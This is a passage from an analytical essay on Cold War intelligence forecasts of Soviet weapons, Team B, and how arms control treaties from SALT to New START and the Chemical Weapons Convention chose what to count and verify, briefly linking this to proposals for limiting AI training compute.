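The error over missiles was larger. Estimates written before the autumn of 1957 predicted the first working Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the estimators predicted an earlier date. In December 1957 they forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four. Air Force intelligence gave even higher forecasts. In June 1961 it predicted up to 1,450 missiles for mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971.

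Garthoff gives two main causes for the missile error: a lack of information, and assumptions that leaned towards the worst case because analysts thought this more prudent. Both affected how analysts interpreted a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. Analysts in the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems. The Air Force took the pause as a sign that the missile had no such problems and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for a better missile.

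Garthoff's deeper objection is that American analysts treated the threat as a given. They almost never considered that Soviet leaders might be responding to American forces, and that American estimates could help create the threat they described. The Soviet side made the same mistake. Garthoff's limited evidence suggested that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated how warlike the West was, and in 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, which lasted through much of the decade.

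It is harder to show that the overestimates themselves drove the arms race. Garthoff concedes that their effect on American policy is hard to judge, and that the United States did not generally tailor its forces to Soviet ones.

The analysts also badly underestimated some Soviet forces. Until early 1957 they expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it had more than twice that number. In February 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union built 709. These bombers and missiles could reach Western Europe and the American bases there but not, in normal use, the United States. American estimators thought mainly about attacks on America and assumed that Soviet planners did the same. They imagined the worst case for their own country and exaggerated that danger while underestimating the danger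 to their allies.

### Forecasts that ran low

By the 1970s many American advocates of arms control believed that the United States routinely overestimated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, attacked this view in 1974. Two years later he set out his evidence at length in the essay *Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?*, which Zarate and Sokolski reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009).

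Wohlstetter compared the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1972 with what the Soviet Union deployed. Most of the 51 forecasts had a high and a low figure. The midpoint was above the true number only twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times.

The forecasts looked better than they were because most of the missiles in each total were ones the Americans had already seen. In an imaginary case Wohlstetter gives, a forecaster predicts each year that the rival will add 10 missiles, and each year it adds 100. In the tenth year, with 900 in place, the forecast is 910 and the true total 1,000. The forecaster seems to be 91 per cent right, but has missed nine-tenths of the year's growth. When Wohlstetter excluded the ICBM silos already finished or under construction, the typical forecast of new ones was about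 a third of the number the Soviet Union later built. The forecasts also got worse as the decade went on.

He attributes part of this to embarrassment over the missile gap. In January 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, warned Congress that earlier estimates had been consistently too high. The new forecast he presented with that warning turned out to be 120 silos too low. Analysts also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted missiles only to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough. By 1967 even the Air Force had changed its view and endorsed the official forecast.

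Garthoff agrees with Wohlstetter that forecasts of Soviet ICBMs from 1963 to 1968 were much too low. In 1964 analysts expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but they had 1,371. So Wohlstetter refuted the claim that American analysts always assumed the worst. Their errors look more like overcorrection. They guessed too high after Sputnik, too low after the missile gap embarrassed them, and too high again from the mid-1970s, after the size of the Soviet force alarmed them.

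Wohlstetter also denied that the two countries were racing. American spending on long-range nuclear forces, in 1976 dollars, fell from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976, while the Soviet Union built up a force of about 1,600 ICBMs. Garthoff's figures suggest that if Soviet leaders were reacting, it was to an earlier American buildup. The United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972. By then the United States had turned to putting several separately targeted warheads on each missile, and in 1980 it still had 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. The dates fit a delayed reaction, but they would also fit a Soviet decision to build a large force whatever the Americans did. Missile counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

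### Team B

As the Soviet force grew, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that the CIA and other intelligence agencies had been underestimating the Soviet Union. In response, it asked for a rival assessment based on the same secret data. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put off the request, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the unusual experiment in 1976.

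Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* traces the quarrel back to the 1960s, when officials began to want estimates of Soviet intentions as well as forces. In 1969 the Nixon administration was seeking congressional support for a missile defence system, and wanted analysts to confirm that a new Soviet missile, the SS-9, carried several separately aimed warheads. The analysts refused, although dissenters recorded their own views in footnotes. Within about a year, Garthoff reports, everyone accepted that the SS-9 did not carry such warheads.

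Of the three outside panels that took part in 1976, two dealt with missile accuracy and air defence. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the third, on Soviet objectives, which became famous as Team B. No panel was asked to see whether Soviet aims were less ambitious and less threatening than the official estimates allowed. According to Team B's report, later published as the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), its mandate was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that they were more so.

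Team B, which has a reputation for worst-case analysis, complained mainly that the agencies paid too little attention to intentions. Analysts relied on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs and intercepted signals, and neglected "soft" data, such as Soviet military writings. This matches Yarhi-Milo's finding that agencies judged rivals mainly by their weapons. Team B argued that analysts then explained the weapons by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, which it called "mirror-imaging". Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts supposed that the Soviet Union wanted only to deter one. Team B believed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they were seeking superiority for that purpose. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

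Intelligence officials who reviewed the report complained in a draft memorandum, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), that the team's view of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented". But they accepted much of the report's criticism. Their own check of the estimates since 1960 confirmed the mirror-imaging, and they agreed that the agencies had not put enough effort into understanding Soviet motives.

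The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It considered outside review legitimate and the technical panels' work useful, but it criticised the panel on Soviet objectives because its members were chosen from one segment of opinion, which predetermined the outcome. It said that the agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with well-known authorities, and that leaks had put a garbled account of the exercise in the newspapers. The committee also observed that intelligence often gave most attention to a nuclear attack, the least likely Soviet action, and less to what the Soviet Union was doing in the rest of the world.

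Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He saw value in worst-case analysis but thought an estimate should not rest mainly on it and should also give the intelligence chief's best judgement of what was likely to happen. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick critics, because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not assess the quality of two estimates while refusing to say which was accurate.

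Wallop's test is easier to apply now. Team B was right that forecasts in the 1960s had been too low, but its own claims about weapons held up poorly. Garthoff finds virtually all its criticisms of the 1976 estimate mistaken. He notes that the team predicted 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when there were 235. It also predicted a mobile missile defence system that the Soviet Union never fielded. When the team learned that the agencies had no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, it found this ominous, and neither finding evidence nor failing to find it could disprove that kind of reasoning.

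The fear that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American ones in their silos became known as the "window of vulnerability". Pavel Podvig's *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008) cites projections of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs by the mid-1980s. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet Union had only 10,700 warheads on all its long-range missiles and bombers combined in 1990.

The official estimates, too, overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range forces, every year from 1974 to 1986. CIA analysts worked out why in 1982. The forecast for each weapon was reasonable by itself, but the Soviet Union could not have afforded all the weapons without a huge rise in spending. Team B had accused the agencies of underestimating the build-up because they looked at each weapons programme in isolation. The agencies did look at programmes this way, but by this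 time it was leading them to overestimate the build-up.

The argument over Soviet intentions is still not fully settled. Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war, and he points out that within ten years of Team B's report Gorbachev was offering deep cuts. Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, replied that Team B had reached some wrong conclusions but had made analysts recognize that Soviet leaders thought differently about nuclear weapons. The journal that reprinted parts of the report in 2025 credits the team with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat, while Garthoff thinks the team's direct effect was small. Some of this disagreement comes from confusing doctrine with intention. Soviet officers wrote about how to fight and win a nuclear war, which is some evidence of how they would have fought one but much weaker evidence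 that their leaders planned to start one.

### Weapons that nobody can count

Better information ended the missile gap. In 1967 President Johnson said that satellite photography alone was worth ten times what the country had spent on space, because it had shown how far off earlier guesses were. "We were building things that we didn't need to build," he said. But the photographs showed only the missiles that existed, not how many the Soviet leaders meant to build, and American forecasts were too low both before and after he spoke.

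*Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* quotes Johnson's remark to explain why software is harder to assess. Herbert Lin, a physicist who directed studies of cyber conflict for the US National Research Council, argues in the paper that analysts exaggerate most when they have little evidence, and that they have very little about a rival's cyber weapons. An analyst who has never seen a foreign tank can still be sure that it won't cross rough ground at 100 miles an hour, but no such limits apply to a hostile program. Someone has to get hold of the program and take it apart to learn what it can do.

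Lin's example is the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program that infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes in January 2003. It would have spread further if not for a mistake in the code that chose which addresses to attack. Nobody could have found the mistake without reading the code. The effect of such a weapon also depends on its target, and a small change in how a network is set up can change the result completely.

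Counting programs does not help either, because copying one takes no effort and a thousand copies are no more dangerous than one that can copy itself. Lin thinks that counting a rival's trained programmers would also be a poor measure, because the skill of the best few matters far more than the total. Armies can rehearse a cyber attack on their own networks, where satellites cannot detect it.

When evidence is this scarce, analysts tend to assume that the rival has every weapon it could have, that each works as well as possible, and that its operators make no mistakes. They know their own side's defences and assume these will perform about as well as usual. Lin points out that a comparison made this way will show the rival ahead even when the two sides are equal. Officials have little use for an assessment that admits to great uncertainty, so analysts have a reason to play the uncertainty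 down, which makes the bias harder to spot.

A government also loses the option of waiting when the weapon is software. When a rival's weapons need silos, the government can wait to arm until it sees digging, which cut its expected loss from 10 to 1.5 in the example. But a programmer can improve a cyber weapon far faster than a factory can change a tank. Without warning, the government must again choose between expected losses of 10 and 15 using a probability that nobody can estimate well, and a planner in that position is likely to assume the worst.

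## Why arms control treaties counted hardware

American and Soviet leaders most feared that the other side would launch a first strike, a surprise attack that would destroy so many of their nuclear weapons that they could not hit back effectively. Banning first strikes would have achieved little, because a plan to strike first is an intention, and either government could have signed the ban and secretly kept its plan. So when the two sides opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, they needed something else to limit.

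Negotiators could work out what to count by working backwards from the attack. Destroying missiles in their silos takes many accurate warheads, usually more than one for each silo. But a warhead is not much bigger than a person and can be hidden from satellites in any guarded building. It needs a missile to reach its target, and although missiles are far larger, spare ones can also be stored indoors. The missile needs a launcher, such as a silo or a tube in a submarine. A silo takes a long time to build, stays where it is and shows up in satellite photographs. In May 1972 the SALT I agreements froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union got the higher ceiling because the United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, according to *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a case study by an American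 air force colonel.

Each step back from the attack made the limit easier to check but a poorer measure of the danger. A launcher count leaves out how accurate the missiles are and how many warheads each one carries, and during the freeze both sides put more warheads on their missiles. It also understates the number of missiles a side can fire if launchers can be reloaded quickly. The next treaty, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979), therefore banned systems for reloading silos quickly and banned storing extra missiles beside them.

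A good object for a treaty has four properties:

- Outsiders can see it. Satellites can photograph a silo but not a warhead in a storeroom.
- They can count it. Seeing is not enough, because a mobile missile in today's photograph may be the one that a satellite photographed somewhere else yesterday.
- It changes slowly. Anyone can count a country's airliners, but if mechanics could turn them into bombers in a few weeks, the count would give little warning of breakout.
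- The count does not depend on trusting the owner. A government can declare how many shells it has in storage, and the figure may be true, but a rival cannot check it from outside.

Silos and battleships have all four properties. Most weapons lack at least one, and although on-site inspections can often make up for what is missing, governments have usually refused to allow them. Proposals to regulate AI by training compute are attempts to find something as suitable for a treaty to count as silos and battleships were.

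### What else inspectors would see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that because arms races are expensive, two rivals would both gain from limits that left the balance between them unchanged. Rivals are usually said to reject such limits because each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a country can always prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side look everywhere. But inspectors who look everywhere also learn things that would help their government in a war.

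In their model, one country might secretly arm and another monitors it. Here is a version with invented numbers. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 100 more to the cheater than it would get if the deal collapsed. The deal saves the two countries 20 between them, and the monitoring country can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because a newly armed country has reason to show its strength, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it. If *d* is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, cheating does not pay as long as

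*20 × (0.1 + 0.9d) ≥ 0.1 × 100 − 1*

which means that *d* must be at least 39 per cent. If the country could arm twice as fast, with a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, *d* would have to be 94 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this lower bound the transparency requirement. When a rival's own satellites and spies can meet it, the deal needs no inspectors.

The upper bound, the security requirement, exists because inspections reveal information that the monitoring country can exploit. Beyond some level of access, that country would do better to use what it had learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the deal. Suppose this happens once inspections are thorough enough to catch 60 per cent of failed attempts. Both sides can then accept any scheme for the slower country that catches between 39 and 60 per cent. No scheme is acceptable to both sides for the faster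 country, because the monitor needs to catch 94 per cent and anything above 60 is unsafe.

If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two countries could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring country would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change their results, but that frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain, since a country might be punished even though it had complied.

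A deal is harder to reach when a weapon is small, quick to build or easy to mistake for something civilian, because inspectors then have to look in more places. It is also harder when other secrets are kept in the same buildings. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on making the explosive material for nuclear weapons to be easier to agree on than a ban on assembling the weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, while assembly could happen at many military bases and would look like ordinary explosives testing. For similar reasons, they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons with a comparable military effect.

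### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq still had the experts to rebuild them, and it had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the war, so only very intrusive inspections would have been convincing. But the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces large enough to hide weapons work were his homes. Washington was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They obstructed visits to the palaces, and senior American officials concluded that they had weapons to hide, although Iraq had suspended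 its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have opened up safely. This goes further than their evidence. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials wanted it for reasons other than his weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The naval treaties therefore had no inspections. Aircraft were a dual-use technology and harder to limit, because the factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Conscription gave armies the same flexibility by leaving a country full of trained men.

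Inspections could have dealt with this, and the Allies had already used them successfully in defeated Germany. Britain refused to accept them at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to help defend France against Germany, and if inspectors revealed "the bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, the French would see how little the promise was worth. The Americans worried that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

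The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty from the start. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would let the Soviets hide less but would also make the Americans reveal more. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's silos without entering its territory.

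Satellites could not keep track of the medium-range missiles that both sides later put on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished these missiles, provided for narrower inspections. Inspectors monitored a single production plant with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

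The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they are only three cases, and Coe and Vaynman chose them. The INF case also has another possible explanation. Soviet leaders decided that inspections would do them little harm only after Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty, came to power. He may have judged the risk of inspections small because he had already decided to accept it.

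Vaynman (2026) gives political change of this kind a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement*. She argues that rivals are more likely to sign agreements when upheaval in one country makes the other less sure what to expect from it. The book catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year, even though the list includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on the losers of wars.

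A government might be 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat on any deal, then lower its estimate to 60 per cent when the rival gets a new leader. It still expects cheating, but a deal now has a fair chance of working, so the government may risk one if it gets heavy monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking", and the INF Treaty is her opening example. Another government might see only a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour would cheat and rely on an informal understanding. If a coup next door raises its estimate to 40 per cent, it wants a written agreement, but simple reporting may be enough. This is "hedging", and it explains why some agreements have hardly any monitoring.

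Rosato treats uncertainty about intentions as a reason for states to compete, but for Vaynman it can also lead them to sign agreements. Her argument also suggests caution about lightly monitored agreements. If these mostly arise between states that already expected each other to comply, their success is poor evidence that light monitoring would restrain a state that wanted to cheat.

### How SALT II counted

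SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,200 launchers could be for missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and no more than 820 of those could be on land. The limits on multiple-warhead missiles were meant to fix the main weakness of the 1972 freeze, but they created a verification problem, because a missile with one warhead looks the same from outside as a missile of the same type with ten.

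The negotiators used a counting rule, which assigned a weapon to a category by a visible or tested feature, regardless of what it carried. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. The same rule applied to launchers, so one test put every launcher of that type under the lower ceilings.

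Flight tests were a good basis for the rule because no military would rely on such a complicated missile without testing it, and the other side could watch the tests. Missiles under test send back radio data about their performance, and each country listened to the other's. The treaty banned encrypting this data when doing so would hinder verification. It also banned shelters over silos and any other deliberate concealment that would interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors.

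The rule deliberately overcounted. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, Soviet silos for single-warhead missiles looked like those for multiple-warhead missiles, so the treaty counted every silo in both areas as holding a multiple-warhead missile. This resembles worst-case planning, but both sides accepted the same pessimistic assumption and got a ceiling in return. A country could avoid being overcounted by making its single-warhead launchers look different.

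In a few places the treaty still relied on trust. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and it committed to staying within that limit in both tests and deployment. The Soviet Union could watch the tests but had no way to look inside the silos.

Because the same airframe could serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter, the treaty exempted an aeroplane of a heavy bomber type from the count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The lack of a bomb bay might qualify, for example. The Soviet Union agreed to give the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

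The standard was lower for telling which existing heavy bombers carried long-range cruise missiles. Any difference visible from outside was enough, even if it had no effect on what the aircraft could carry. The American air force later added curved fairings to the wing roots of its cruise-missile B-52s so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The fairings were a reliable label only if the air force did not put the missiles on unmarked aircraft. Tupolev-142s, submarine hunters closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, needed no distinguishing feature because the negotiators exempted them by name "in their current configuration".

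SALT II never came into force. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. Each government nevertheless said it would respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did, and both largely kept to them until 1986.

### The Backfire bomber

In 1969, an American satellite photographed a new bomber with movable wings at a factory in Kazan. It was the Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. Over the next ten years, the American and Soviet governments argued about whether it belonged in the SALT count, and so did the agencies in Washington.

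Part of the argument was about how far the Backfire bomber could fly. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* reports that the CIA put the range at 6,500 to 7,700 kilometres, while Air Force intelligence put it at 10,000. The real figure was about 6,800. Two British aviation journalists had come close by tracing a grainy magazine photograph and calculating that the aircraft could hold 50 tonnes of fuel. The manufacturer later gave the figure as 54.

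But a correct estimate of the Backfire's range would not have settled the matter. SALT II classed a land-based missile as intercontinental if it could fly more than 5,500 kilometres, and even the CIA's lowest estimate for the Backfire was above that. Unlike a missile, a bomber normally has to return, but a Backfire on a one-way flight at high altitude could have bombed part of the United States and landed in a third country. By early 1975, Croker reports, all the agencies involved in SALT agreed that the Backfire had at least this marginal ability, but they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would ever use it that way.

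The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count the Soviet Backfire bomber because it could reach the United States. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the CIA gave more weight to its apparent purpose. The Soviet Union divided its Backfires about equally between its long-range air force and its navy, positioned them for attacks on Europe and on ships, and had few tankers to refuel them in the air. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) noted that Moscow had maintained all along that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and so fell outside the talks.

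The Chiefs were being consistent, since SALT counted missiles by what they could do and ignored where their owners meant to aim them. But the same test would also have covered American bombers based in Europe. The Soviet Union had argued since 1969 that any weapon able to hit the other side's homeland was strategic, and American negotiators had worked for years to keep those bombers out of the count. So each side applied the capability test only to the other's aircraft.

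Counting the Backfire would also have forced the Soviet Union to scrap one more missile launcher or bomber for each Backfire counted. It declared 2,504 launchers and heavy bombers when it signed SALT II, so it already had to scrap 254 to get down to the limit of 2,250.

Brezhnev gave President Ford his personal word in July 1975 that the Backfire could not be used against the United States, but the Americans wanted more. In January 1976 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, offered to exempt the 120 already built if later ones counted. He then proposed a limit of 275 until 1982. Neither offer led to an agreement. By 1977 Brezhnev saw the matter as one of honour, and the Carter administration gave up on counting the aircraft and asked for assurances instead.

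In September 1977 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read a draft to Cyrus Vance, Kissinger's successor. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* preserves the text. Gromyko said that the Backfire had a radius of action of 2,200 kilometres. He added that the Soviet Union did not intend to give it intercontinental range, whether by increasing that radius or refuelling it in the air, and would not increase its rate of production. Vance later asked for limits on forward bases and training too, but Gromyko rejected parts of the proposal. He also refused to say what the current production rate was.

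The question was still open at the Vienna summit. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement much like the 1977 draft but without the figure for the radius. When Carter asked him to confirm that the present rate was 30 a year, Gromyko refused to answer. Carter complained the next day that he had come to Vienna believing the matter was resolved. Brezhnev then threw up his hands, confirmed that the rate was 30, and called this another Soviet concession.

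A draft report by the Senate Armed Services Committee called the assurance false, because in it the Soviet Union promised not to give the Backfire an ability that American intelligence knew it already had. The aircraft had carried refuelling probes since the first production version. Critics in the Senate expected nearly 400 Backfires by 1985, enough to increase the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver by at least a quarter. A House panel warned that American satellites could miss improvements to the aircraft. Others pointed out that the Americans had only an English text with no Russian signature. The Foreign Relations Committee wanted to make ratification conditional on Moscow explicitly agreeing that the assurance was legally binding.

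The treaty's defenders replied that the Backfire did not matter much. Defense Department officials described it as "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber", and in a nuclear war it would have arrived hours after thousands of missile warheads. Senator Sam Nunn, who was undecided about the treaty, thought the bomber was useless for a first strike and that it would be foolish to waste it on a one-way trip. In return for leaving it out, the United States protected its aircraft in Europe and its cruise missiles, which the defence secretary, Harold Brown, valued far more. It also kept the right to build a similar bomber.

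Analysts could check the settlement's production ceiling by watching one factory and counting the aircraft that came out. They could not check what Soviet leaders intended to do with the aircraft, but the settlement's promise about use was still partly verifiable. Regular missions to America would have needed tankers, and Vance told the Senate that satellites and other sensors would detect Backfires being paired with them.

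The defenders were largely right about what followed. American photo analysts counted 30.5 new Backfires in the year to July 1983. Senator Carl Levin had wondered whether a 31st or 32nd aircraft would justify abandoning the treaty, and nobody argued that the extra half did. The Soviet Union never built the tankers, and it used Backfires for conventional bombing in Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This does not prove that the assurance worked, because the Soviet Union may never have wanted a force of intercontinental Backfires.

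The restraint also did not last. In October 2018 a source told the Russian news agency Interfax (2018) that all modernised Backfires would have refuelling equipment, giving them a range comparable to a strategic bomber's. New START counted Russia's Tu-160 and Tu-95MS bombers but not the Backfire.

### After New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, came closer than SALT II to counting the weapons themselves. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors could visit a missile base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this gave enough transparency without revealing too much. The treaty kept a counting rule for bombers, under which each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

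New START expired on 5 February 2026. On their arms control podcast two days later, Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Any such deal would have ended in August, and it had no successor. On 5 August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two sides were not holding talks. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks were overdue (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

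In November 2026, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. This was a statement of intentions and set no limits. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons.

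Either side could now expand its deployed forces without building anything, because both have spare warheads in storage and missiles that carry fewer than they could. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said Washington had confirmed it was ready to put warheads back on missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti). Inspectors no longer count the warheads on each missile, and satellites would not reveal added ones because the missiles and silos would look the same.

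## Treaties that limit purpose or use

Some arms control agreements limit hardware, as SALT II and New START did by counting missiles, launchers and bombers. Others let a country keep an object but restrict how it may use the object or for what purpose it may keep it. Some of these restrictions have worked much better than others.

A single treaty can mix several kinds of limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 together with the SALT I freeze, restricted defences against long-range missiles. It limited possession by allowing each side no more than 100 launchers at a defended site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000). It also limited conduct by banning tests of other equipment, such as anti-aircraft missiles, as a defence against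 long-range missiles, but it did not cap the number of anti-aircraft missiles either side could have. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains a limit on purpose, under which the same drum of chemicals is legal or illegal depending on what its owner means to do with it.

| Kind of limit | What the rule covers | Treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| **Possession** | Which objects a party may have | ABM Treaty: no more than 100 launchers at a site |
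| **Purpose** | What a party may have an object for | Chemical Weapons Convention: toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" |
| **Conduct** | What a party may do with an object it is allowed to have | ABM Treaty: a duty "not to test them in an ABM mode" |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate that visits factories all over the world, even though the treaty's limits depend on purpose. A rule about purpose is a rule about intention, which ought to make it the hardest kind to enforce.

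### What a chemical is for

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not simply ban poisonous chemicals, because some have civilian uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water and phosgene is used to make plastics, but both killed soldiers in the First World War. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes, can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. A list of banned substances would have had to omit these chemicals or shut down much of the chemical industry, and a government could have evaded it by inventing a new poison.

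The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries it out, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical, and every ingredient for making one, is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. Those purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, such as in rocket fuel. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

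The exception for permitted purposes applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", because inspectors can check quantities but cannot see what a factory manager intends. Suppose an ink factory buys 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year but uses only 40 to make ink. The other 20 tonnes would be enough to make about 26 tonnes of mustard gas, so the factory has to show where they went. The amount of a chemical does not grow in storage, so a gap in the accounts is some evidence of a forbidden purpose.

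Although the convention defines a weapon by intention, much of the checking is about capability. The OPCW relies on countries' declarations to know where to look. A country's first declarations are due within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, according to *Information About the Convention*, a summary by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, set the thresholds. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on Schedule 1, such as the nerve agent sarin. For thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, a country must declare any plant that handles more than one tonne a year, and inspectors may make routine visits to plants that handle more than ten. For phosgene, on Schedule 3, the corresponding figures are 30 and 200 tonnes. The convention also judges some plants by their production capacity, meaning how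 much they could make in a year.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which totaled more than 72,000 tonnes.

The system is much weaker against small or undeclared quantities. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, so inspectors were not tracking it, but the cylinders were still chemical weapons under the purpose test. The test also covered the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, although members did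 not add Novichok agents to the schedules until the following year.

### The same test without inspectors

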